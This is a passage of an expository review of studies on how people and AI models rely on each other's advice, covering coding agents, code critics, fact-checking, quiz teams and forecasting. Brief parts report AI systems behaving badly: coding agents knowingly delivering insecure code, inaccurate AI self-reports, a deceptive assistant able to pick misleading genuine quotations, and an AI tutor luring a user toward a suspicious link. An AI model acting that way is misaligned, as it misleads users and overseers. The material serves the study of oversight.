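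Lack of knowledge explains only some of these failures. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), agents recognised the risk in 90 of the 434 runs that produced a target flaw, but delivered the insecure code anyway. ("Vibe coding" means describing the software and having an agent write the code.) Asking for production-ready code seems to have helped agents supply missing security rules, but not refuse insecure instructions. Failures caused by unstated security rules fell from 24.2% to 6.1%, while failures caused by insecure instructions rose from 8.3% to 25.0%.

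Reading an agent's account of its work is not a safe substitute for checking the code. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined an AI's responses during real development sessions. About 94% of the AI's checkable factual statements were accurate, but because a response can contain many statements, more than one in five responses contained at least one error.

When an agent delivers a whole application, programmers often don't make decisions about individual suggestions. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) points out that the agent's choices about logins and input checks then determine the application's security, often without anyone reading the relevant lines. In the switching model, both switching rates approach 1, so people's accuracy approaches the agent's. An automatic check can still help when nobody reads the code, but a warning can do little.

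### How an automatic check separates benefit from harm

An automatic check changes what happens after a programmer accepts a suggestion. Suppose a check rejects a share c_W of wrong programs and, by mistake, a share c_R of right ones. If the programmer goes back to her own solution whenever the check rejects the assistant's, then

B = s_R(1 − c_R)(1 − u_R)

H = s_W(1 − c_W)u_W

In the earlier example, people are right 70% of the time alone and the assistant is right 80% of the time. A programmer who accepts every suggestion has a benefit of 0.30 and a harm of 0.70, and ends up 80% accurate. If an automatic check rejects 80% of wrong programs and 5% of right ones, the benefit falls slightly to 0.285, the harm falls to 0.14, and her accuracy rises to 90%. This improvement comes entirely from the check, since she is no better than before at telling good suggestions from bad.

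The calculation depends on what she does after a rejection. If she asks the assistant to try again until something passes, the check can protect her less. If the assistant can't solve a problem and each wrong attempt has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 89%. Sandoval and colleagues tested something similar. They had a model write the shopping-list program alone, with up to ten attempts per function to get one that compiled. In the five solutions they audited, 49 of 55 functions compiled, but only 18 passed the basic tests.

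How much an automatic check helps depends on which errors it can catch. A type checker examines a program without running it. Each value has a type, such as number or text, and the checker rejects operations that make no sense for those types, such as multiplying a customer's name by a price. It covers every possible input, including ones nobody has thought of. But it usually can't detect that a program adds a discount instead of subtracting it, because both operations use numbers. It may also reject a program that would have run correctly.

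A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It can catch the discount error if someone specifies the right total, but it can't guarantee that the program works on other inputs. Programmers can cover more inputs with a fuzzer, a tool that runs the program on large numbers of random inputs and looks for crashes. A fuzzer won't detect a wrong total unless someone gives it a rule for recognising one.

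In the shopping-list experiment, basic tests filtered out many functions that didn't work but did not lower the average number of severe security flaws per function. In the assisted group, 124 of the 204 functions that compiled also passed the tests. Severe flaws averaged 2.21 per function among all those that compiled and 2.24 among those that passed.

A machine-checked proof goes further than a test because it covers all inputs. The programmer states a property in a formal language, for example that a sorted list contains the same items as the original. Someone, possibly the AI, then writes a proof that the program has this property, and a small checking program verifies every step. A sound checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, however persuasive it is, so the programmer doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it, even if that was a deceptive assistant.

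### A function that passes its tests

One student in the shopping-list experiment accepted a suggested function that turns an item into a line of text, such as "2 * apples @ $12.50". The function writes this line into a space that another part of the program has set aside. A definition at the top of the file limits the line to 100 characters, including an invisible one that marks the end, but the function doesn't apply this limit.

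The function compiles, because in C a pointer to a short text has the same type as a pointer to a long one. It also passes the basic tests. It works with "apples", but a name 90 characters long makes a line of 103 characters, plus the end marker. The function then writes the last four characters over whatever the computer has stored next to the space, which can crash the program or give an attacker a way in. The function failed Sandoval and colleagues' larger set of tests, but only because one test gave it nowhere to write.

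Stronger checks exist for this error. Some newer languages, such as Go and Rust, guard against it by default. A programmer who stays with C can require a proof that the function writes no more than 100 characters for any item. No such proof is possible for the student's version, because the 90-character name makes it write more than 100.

Sandoval and colleagues recommend fixing this with a version that stops writing when the space is full. That version is memory-safe, and a proof checker would accept the proof that it is. But with the 90-character name, it cuts off the line just after "$1", so the shopper sees a price of $1 for an item that costs $12.50.

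The programmer can add a property requiring the line to show the full price. Someone then has to decide how the function should handle long names, such as by shortening them or refusing the item. The proof removes the risk that the program lacks the stated property, but not the risk that the property isn't the one people wanted. This is usually still an improvement, since a property can be much shorter than the program and easier to read. But an assistant that proposes both the property and the program can mislead someone who approves the property without thinking about prices.

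The same applies to tests. An assistant that misunderstands a request may write a wrong program and then a test that expects the wrong result. The program passes the test, which gives the programmer more reason to think it is correct.

### A model trained to criticise code

Many requirements are hard to state formally, so programmers also ask people or AI models to review code. They need this help because checking by eye is unreliable. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites some studies in which inspecting data by eye exposed errors, and others in which it made programmers overconfident in wrong results. In one study it cites, highlighting parts of the code according to the probability the model had assigned them did not change programmers' behaviour.

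*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early attempt at an AI reviewer, developed at OpenAI from a GPT-4 model. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked criticisms of the code, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT. It caught far more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on a review.

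CriticGPT also reported more bugs that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues found that a critic that makes more claims is more likely both to catch a real bug and to invent one. They could adjust how strongly the system favoured longer criticisms, but this did not make it better at distinguishing real bugs from imaginary ones. Reducing the number of missed bugs therefore increased the number of invented ones, and benefit and harm were linked for the same reason as in the switching model. Training did make the critic better at telling them apart, since CriticGPT caught more of the naturally occurring bugs than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, and a larger share of its claims were true.

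Pairing the critic with a person also improved the balance between catching real bugs and making false claims. Contractors started from the critic's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. They often deleted comments and less often added any. Their reviews were about as comprehensive as the critic's own but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, a combination that no setting of the critic alone achieved. The contractors evidently recognised some of the false claims, even though they would have missed many of the real bugs without the critic.

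Contractors using the critic wrote much more comprehensive reviews than those working alone, but they also reported more bugs that did not exist, so some of the critic's errors got past them. The experiment measured the reviews, not the resulting programs. A falsely reported bug may waste ten minutes of a programmer's time or lead her to break code that worked.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, most of them not about code, that a reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, contractors who read its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without criticisms, a second reviewer gave a substantially lower rating to only 6% of answers rated flawless. This is encouraging, but the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a convincing false criticism could also have lowered a rating.

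CriticGPT is now an old system, and McAleese and colleagues tested it on short pieces of code. They did not study flaws spread across many files, which are common in programs that agents write today.

### AI auditors that trust reassurance

AI reviewers increasingly work with other tools, and like people, they can over-rely on the advice they get. In *Trusting the Tool* by Liu and Gao (2026), the advice came from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The researchers took pairs of functions from real projects, one with a vulnerability and one with the vulnerability repaired, and asked language models to judge each function alongside the analyser's notes. Some notes were true. Others were false, either listing a safety check that the code lacked (a false assurance) or listing a check as missing when it was there (a false alarm).

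The study covered 16,572 audits by eleven model configurations from four companies. When given true notes about the relevant operation, deepseek-chat detected 75% of the vulnerable functions, compared with 64% when given false assurances about it. Detection fell by 13 to 19 points in four of seven newer models. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy on the repaired functions. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 67% to 79%, because the model looked where the alarms pointed and found the check.

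The 11-point drop for deepseek-chat compares wrong notes with right ones, so it measures the benefit of right notes plus the harm of wrong ones (B + H), as in the mammography experiment without an unaided group. Here, some audits without notes are available for comparison. Relevant true notes raised detection of vulnerable functions by about 6 points, which would leave roughly 5 points of harm from false assurances. Both estimates are noisy, but part of the drop is clearly benefit that the model missed.

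The models' answers suggest why false alarms and false assurances have different effects. During the audit, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually recognise a false assurance, but it often didn't check for one during the audit. A "normal" label on a mammogram poses the same danger, since it gives the reader a reason to move on. One model, qwen-plus, showed the opposite pattern, disputing false assurances more often than false alarms.

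Telling the auditor to be careful did not reliably help. When Liu and Gao presented assurances as claims that still needed checking, accuracy under false assurances rose by 18 points on the functions they had used to choose this wording. On new functions, the gain was about 8 points and could have been chance. Checking every note in a separate step and then showing the auditor which ones the code contradicted worked better. In a test on new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did not lower its accuracy when the notes were true.

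This is the pattern we would expect if benefit and harm were separable, at least for one model. For qwen-plus, the gain was 6 points with false assurances and the loss was 5 points with true notes, and neither was statistically significant. The test also favoured the method, because the false assurances concerned the operations that the repair had changed, so refuting one showed the auditor where to look for the vulnerability. An ordinary analyser's mistakes may be harder to refute and less revealing.

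The separate step roughly doubles the number of calls to the model. Its success fits the idea behind automatic checks, that someone or something should compare a claim with the code before the claim influences a judgment. But the step still produces a language model's opinion, whereas a valid proof settles whether the program has the stated property.

### Learning a library with and without AI

Programmers who rely on tests, proofs and reviewers still have to decide what to test, what to prove and which criticisms to believe. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied whether developers gain the understanding this requires when an AI helps them write unfamiliar code. They recruited 52 people who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write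 complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

Developers who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was largest on debugging questions. Those without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them to debug. The assistant didn't save a statistically significant amount of time on average, but everyone who had it finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it didn't.

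How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and distinguished six patterns.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to debug or verify code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
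| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, close to the group without AI, while the twelve in the first three averaged about 33%. If the patterns caused those differences, an assistant designed to encourage questions could preserve learning without withholding help. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked conceptual questions may have been more interested or more capable to begin with. An experiment would have to assign the patterns at random to test whether they caused the differences.

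Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place, says one reason people will still need coding skills is to catch errors. The trial supports the concern only indirectly, because it measured what people failed to learn in about half an hour, not skills they had lost, and nobody had to review an agent's faulty program afterwards. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, as with the endoscopists who found fewer adenomas once the AI was off. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that current data can't show whether AI is eroding skills across the population, because records of AI use show what people produce with it, not what they could do alone.

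If understanding does decline, ordinary measurements of B and H can make the assistant look safer. Suppose, for illustration, that the quiz scores are unaided accuracies and that people switch to the assistant's suggestion half the time, whether it is right or wrong. At an unaided accuracy of 67%, the benefit is 0.17 and the harm 0.34. At 50%, both are 0.25. The benefit rises and the harm falls because the people have become worse programmers, although the assistant hasn't changed.

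In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), some software engineering students described becoming even more dependent on AI to fix bugs once they no longer understood their code. One checked an answer by asking a different model, but the models "kept giving similar answers". Automatic checks don't get weaker as a programmer's understanding fades. A type checker applies the same rules to a beginner's code as to an expert's, but a beginner is less likely to notice that a property about memory doesn't protect the price.

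## Fact-checkers shown evidence instead of a verdict

Someone has to compare a factual sentence about history or nutrition with a source, because no tool can reject a false one the way a compiler rejects a faulty program. An assistant can do the tedious work of finding and quoting the source, then leave the judgment to the reader. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested whether showing people evidence without a verdict keeps the benefit of good advice and avoids the harm of bad advice. The test is unusually direct because the researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, varied which parts of one AI's output people saw and reported accuracy separately for sentences the AI judged rightly and wrongly.

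### Checking sentences written by a chatbot

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, had given users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one, from an answer about why some lakes are green, is that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilize algae. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority view counted as the truth.

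The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check a sentence in steps. It split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out useful quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. A program confirmed that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results. Jain and colleagues ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence, which matched its accuracy fairly well.

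The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no AI, were individually right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority vote of several people's ratings of the same sentence raised this to 80.6%.

Since the AI was better overall, the researchers accepted its verdict whenever its confidence exceeded 62% and gave people only the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people's majority vote 71.3%, so the combination was right on 89.3% of all the sentences. The gain may be a little smaller on new material, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences.

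Sending people only the sentences on which the AI is unsure leaves many of its errors unchecked. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and only about 111 of these were among the 280 that went to people. The other 125 were among the 1,638 sentences on which it was confident. It was right on 92% of those, which is better than people managed, but giving people better help would not catch the remaining errors because people never see those sentences.

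### What people saw, and how they did

For the main experiment, Jain and colleagues divided about 720 people among ten conditions. One group had no help. Another saw only the AI's searches and their results. A third also saw quotations the AI had selected. In the sample output, which checks a sentence calling strawberries a good source of vitamin C, one quotation gives the adult requirement as 40 mg a day and another gives the content of raw strawberries as 58.8 mg per 100 grams. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two full write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Everyone with help also saw warnings that the help could be misleading.

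The table gives results for the 280 low-confidence sentences. The figures marked "about" follow from the overall accuracies and regression coefficients in the paper.

| Help | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | B (points) | H (points) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | – | – | 67.3% |
| Search results only | about 71% | about 65% | about 0 | about −4 | 68.7% |
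| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 8 | −2.5 | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 15 | about 17 | 69.8% |
| Two opposed arguments | about 69% | about 59% | about −2 | about 3 | 64.9% |

Showing reasoning with a verdict helped people most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 61.5% to about 45%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Adding the AI's confidence changed little, with 84% accuracy when the AI was right and a similar fall when it was wrong.

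People who saw only the evidence gained 8 points when the AI was right, and when it was wrong they did slightly better than people without help. Withholding the reasoning and verdict removed a little under half of the largest benefit and all of the measured harm, so on these figures the benefit can be separated from the harm.

Over all 280 sentences, the full write-up corrects about 25 of a person's answers and spoils about 18, while the evidence corrects about 14 and, on balance, spoils none. Evidence gives higher accuracy here because the AI was wrong so often on these sentences. If B and H stayed the same, showing the reasoning and verdict would give higher accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. B and H would probably change on easier sentences, but Jain and colleagues found that some of the more leading forms of help outperformed evidence where the AI was more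 confident. A designer who wants the highest average accuracy might therefore show a verdict when the AI is confident, while one who fears a single persuasive error might still withhold it.

The experiment does not establish which part of the write-up lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score lowered it significantly (p = 0.04). A verdict alone also lowered it, but the drop fell just short of significance, so the data don't show that showing the verdict alone is safer.

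### How firm the result is

When the AI is wrong, showing evidence may still do harm that is too small to detect. If the estimate for evidence is about as precise as those for the other conditions, the data are compatible with anything from a 6-point harm to a 10-point gain. Even a 6-point harm would be little more than a third of the harm from showing reasoning with a verdict. The benefit is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 13 points.

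The benefit of evidence could also be due to chance. Evidence was the only one of nine forms of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had any effect, there would still be roughly a one in ten chance that the best of them would look this good. The finding that reasoning with a verdict harms people when the AI is wrong is much more secure than the finding that evidence helps them.

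The AI's evidence can be sound even when its verdict is wrong. Suppose it quotes both vitamin C figures correctly but concludes that strawberries contain too little. A reader who sees only the quotations has the evidence she needs, but her answer is still counted among those for sentences the AI got wrong. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence may often have been sound in such cases. The 64.0% is still a fair measure of what happens when a developer hides this AI's mistaken verdicts. It doesn't show that people can resist misleading evidence, because help from good quotations may have offset harm from bad ones. An assistant trying to mislead could choose genuine quotations that leave a false impression, and they would all pass the word-for-word check.

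Paying people to be accurate did not protect them from bad advice. In a further test, anyone who got at least 80% of their ratings right earned a bonus that doubled their hourly pay. Among people working without help, accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. Seeing the AI's reasoning with a verdict lowered accuracy on those sentences by roughly 25 points, a larger drop than before the bonus, partly because unaided accuracy was now higher. Evidence again did no measurable harm, but its overall benefit was no longer statistically significant (72.4% accuracy, against 68.9% without help).

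The case for evidence weakened further as raters gained practice. In a later round with many of the same people, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%. Evidence no longer helped, and the fullest write-up, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). The switching model predicts this 4.1-point loss if people can't tell right advice from wrong and switch at a rate of 0.3, because the AI was now 13.6 points less accurate than they were (0.3 × 13.6 ≈ 4.1). The practised raters may have learned to find good sources themselves, in which case the AI's quotations would add little.

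Practice also makes the headline result harder to interpret. Routing combined with evidence reached 91.3% accuracy on the full set, two points more than routing with unaided raters, but the evidence group included people who had taken part before. In the later round, when everyone had had the chance to practise, routing reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with evidence. People who saw evidence also spent much longer on each sentence than people without help.

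### Two opposed arguments

Some AI safety researchers have proposed having two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, so that each exposes the other's mistakes. The last condition was a simple version of this, with one argument on each side and no replies. It did no significant harm when the AI's preferred verdict was wrong, but it also didn't help when that verdict was right, and overall accuracy was slightly lower than without help.

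An assistant that people ignore produces the same result, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many people did ignore it. The two write-ups were together twice as long as the next longest form of help, and nobody had trained the AI to argue for a side it had not chosen. In earlier experiments they cite, debate helped mainly when the AIs had information that the judge lacked, but here the judges could search the web themselves. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against debate in general, but it shows that presenting both sides is not enough to help people recognise the better one.

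### Two candidate answers

Another way to make an assistant less leading is to have it offer its two most likely answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions covering science, long reading passages, factual searches and spotting deception by AI systems. On the questions where the AI was least confident, people saw both answers, each with a short explanation.

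| | People without the two answers | People with the two answers | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's main answer right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (5.8 to 29.0) |
| AI's main answer wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (−2.2 to 12.7) |

The benefit is 17.4 points and the harm is, if anything, negative, but Xu and colleagues describe the result as overreliance. When the AI's main answer was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, and only 22.0% of those answers were right, compared with 28.9% when people rejected the suggestions. Xu and colleagues also expected good judges of advice to improve on both groups of questions, but the improvement on the questions the AI got wrong was not significant.

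Both descriptions can be true, as they were for the developers who accepted a flawed database query. Most people who adopted a wrong suggestion would have been wrong anyway, since people without the suggestions answered only 19.3% of these questions correctly. Comparing people who adopted the suggestions with people who rejected them also doesn't show that the suggestions misled anyone, since someone who already knows the answer has good reason to reject a wrong one.

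The low baseline limits how much harm was possible, as it did for the physicians looking at skin disease, but here the data are still informative. On questions the AI got right, people switched to the right answer at a rate of about 0.31. If they had switched away from the right answer at the same rate when the AI was wrong, their accuracy would have fallen by about 6 points, and the confidence interval rules out a loss of more than about 2. But only 46 people gave all the assisted answers, so the interval may be too narrow. People in the unaided group could also consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them entirely, so the baseline was not strictly unaided.

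The suggestions also clearly misled people on some questions, which the average doesn't show. On 15 of the full set of 191 low-confidence questions, both suggestions were wrong, and the majority answer was correct without them but wrong with them. More than half of these 15 were factual searches, where people may have relied on a wrong suggestion instead of searching properly. On other questions, the AI's second suggestion was sometimes right when its first was wrong, but people didn't always choose it because they tended to settle on the first and discount the second. Some statistical methods can guarantee that a list includes the right answer at a chosen rate, but a list of two suggestions has no such guarantee.

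Xu and colleagues also tested routing by confidence, on a wider range of questions than Jain and colleagues had, and found almost no gain. Accuracy rose from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3% for the combination, and the study had little chance of reliably detecting a difference that small. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did not identify these well. On the questions about deception, which an overseer would most want a person to check, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Routing depends on the AI having lower confidence when it is wrong, but in one set of these questions it was wrong about 40% of the time while remaining highly confident.

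In a third design, the assistant split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was sure of, asked people about the rest, and assembled the final answer itself. This had no significant effect on average, but it failed on every deception question. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a suspicious link. The assistant split the question about this conversation into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the lesson, and never asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to judge that.

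### Evidence alongside a verdict

In most products, people see evidence together with a conclusion. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart and never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI rated this false, with 31% certainty, and people could open two documents beside the verdict. According to one document, a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less.

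Everyone saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open the documents. A third of the participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another third saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. All participants then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. The experimenters arranged for the AI to be wrong on half the claims.

| Explanation | Used the prediction when it was right | Used the prediction when it was wrong |
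|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Participants used both right and wrong predictions slightly more when the verdict was explained and slightly less when the uncertainty was explained, but none of these differences was significant. If real, they would fit the link between benefit and harm seen when lay people judged moles. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have the evidence available.

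Every group saw the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much of the result is due to it. B and H are unknown because no group worked without the AI and because choosing more research is not a wrong answer. The gap of nearly 38 points between people's use of right and wrong predictions may partly reflect what they would have believed without the AI.

The study shows more clearly that people will read evidence if it is easy to reach. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on links to outside sources far less often, in one case 22–28% of the time. Explanations seem to have reduced checking. Among people who got no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that got one. In early trials, when people only had to judge whether a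 claim was true, they often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the task to make them consider its prediction.

Readers had trouble judging the quality of what they read. The researchers withheld the names of the sources, and some readers took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. Warren and colleagues warn that selective or out-of-context quotation could be highly persuasive, and Jain and colleagues' quotation check does not prevent this either.

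### Quiz teams with two AI helpers

Two AIs can check each other, but they can also outnumber a person who is right. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players competing in teams, each with two AI teammates chosen from a pool of 16. On the relevant questions, a team first agreed on an answer without the AIs, then saw each AI's answer, confidence score and explanation before giving a final answer.

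The teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AIs' answers and 81.7% afterwards. When they started right, they switched to a wrong answer only 1.7% of the time. When they started wrong and a correct AI answer was available, they failed to adopt it 3.9% of the time.

The 1.7% understates how easily the teams could be misled, because in most of the cases it covers, at least one AI supported their right answer. Teams were most likely to give up a right answer when neither AI supported it, which they did in 8 of 62 cases (12.9%). Gor and colleagues describe this danger as two AIs agreeing on a wrong answer, and put the rate at over 10%. Their detailed breakdown doesn't isolate such cases, so in some of the eight, the two AIs may have given different wrong answers.

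Even so, the two switching rates are far apart. Teams switched to right advice at a rate of roughly 0.96, but to wrong advice at only 0.13 when their own answer was right and neither AI backed it. The players' knowledge of their own limits probably explains much of this gap. In about half the cases they had no answer or weren't confident in it, and they then nearly always took an AI's answer. When they were right but neither AI agreed, they gave way in 5 of 56 cases if they were confident and 3 of 6 if they were unsure. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the earlier example of a user who knows which questions she finds easy. The setting also favoured collaboration, because the question writers had looked for topics on which people and AIs have different weaknesses.

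The largest loss of benefit came from false agreement. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other AI gave the right one, the team failed to switch in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). The doctors whose AI repeated their mistaken diagnoses faced a similar problem, although the teams' AIs answered without seeing what the team had said.

The confidence scores were little help in deciding which AI to believe. Different people had built the 16 AIs, and 90% confidence from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. Teams that chose an answer by its confidence score were right only about half the time. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more useful, and teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when given such explanations. But players were also drawn to explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, which were weak evidence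 that the answer was right.

In another part of the game, an AI could answer before anyone had checked it, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence after hearing about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the team asked to mute the AI for the rest of the game. Muting protects a team from a run of wrong answers, and eight of the nine teams scored more points with it than they would have without it. But the teams had to see some mistakes before they knew a run had begun, and 73% of their decisions to mute came later than the best moment. Another 18% came too early, by about ten questions on average in a game of twenty, and the teams lost right answers they would otherwise have had.

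## Forecasters given a good, a poor or a deceptive assistant

In the best-known experiment on forecasting with an AI assistant, people given an assistant built to forecast badly while sounding sensible did better than the control group. This is surprising, because such an assistant should do a lot of damage. Unlike a fact-checker, who can compare a sentence with a source, a forecaster can't check a prediction until the event happens, and can judge the assistant only by its reasoning, record and tone.

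### Six questions and three assistants

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people six questions about the end of December (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Each answer was a number, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea during the month. Everyone had to send an assistant at least one message and could then use it as much as they liked.

Two of the three assistants ran on GPT-4-Turbo, then among OpenAI's best models, and had no internet access. The researchers told the first to work like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. They told it to start from base rates (how often similar things have happened), adjust for current information and give a range. They told the second to ignore base rates, take an extreme position, admit no uncertainty and pose as a superforecaster. The control group had DaVinci-003,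 a much weaker model told to give no forecasts.

The score was the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so lower was better. To make errors in flights comparable with errors in roubles, the researchers divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. Before this step, they trimmed the most extreme 5% of errors at each end, and afterwards they capped the rest at three standard deviations.

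The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the poor one (28% lower). Chance could explain the difference between the two assistants' results.

One question, about Bitcoin's hash rate (the number of calculations the network performs per second), had a large effect on this result. Many people seem to have entered something like the price of a bitcoin, which is far smaller. Users of the poor assistant gave much higher answers, which were closer to the correct one. Without this question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the poor one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues excluded the question after seeing the data, so the evidence that the good assistant helped more than the poor one is weaker than the evidence that both helped.

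### Why the poor assistant helped

The researchers also asked both assistants the six questions directly. The first two columns of figures show how far each assistant's own forecast was from the outcome, and the last three show people's average errors.

| Question | Good assistant | Poor assistant | People, control | People, good assistant | People, poor assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
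| Migrants arriving by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted online | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The poor assistant was less accurate on every question, but on four of the six its forecast was within 70% of the outcome. The prompt biased the model without removing its information about rough magnitudes. A figure that is 46% too high is still very useful to someone who has no idea how many planes fly in a day.

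The scoring gives a lot of credit for this kind of help. If the poor assistant's users had copied its forecast of flights, their average error of 0.03 would mean that one unit on the scale was about 15 times the true number of flights. Predicting no flights would then have produced an error of about 0.07, far below the control group's 0.39. An average error that large comes from a few wildly high guesses, and the assistant seems to have helped mainly by preventing them.

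The poor assistant lowered the mean error but nearly doubled the median, which is less affected by wild guesses. With the Bitcoin question left out, the median error averaged 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the poor one. We would expect this pattern if the poor assistant helped people who had no idea of the answer and misled people who would have been roughly right.

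People may also have discounted the poor assistant's numbers. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports that in a forecasting game with 69 players, people who saw recommendations from two AIs gave about a third of the weight to their own first estimate. Discounting could explain why bad advice did little harm, but not why it helped. It also would not have prevented much harm on the migrant question. Someone whose estimate was exactly right, but who gave two thirds of the weight to the poor assistant, would have ended up more than 300% too high.

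If people had been filtering out bad advice, better forecasters should have benefited more from the poor assistant than worse ones did. Schoenegger and colleagues found no such difference, though they measured skill with only a few short questions.

The control group is another possible explanation. It used a weak model that refuses to forecast, and may have done worse than people with no assistant would have. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment did not test this. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that even their stronger assistants might lower accuracy compared with working alone, but think this unlikely. They suggest that discussing the future in numbers made people think harder, whatever the quality of the numbers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment does not isolate the mechanism. The migrant question counts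 against the idea that discussion alone was enough, because people could discuss it just as freely with the poor assistant, yet their error was hardly lower than the control group's.

An assistant's benefit when it is right and its harm when it is wrong can't be calculated from this experiment. Calculating them would require a group working without an assistant and a rule for when a numerical forecast counts as right. If a forecast within 20% of the outcome counted as right, the good assistant was right on four of the six questions and the poor one on one. With so few questions, separate averages for those an assistant got right and those it got wrong would mean little.

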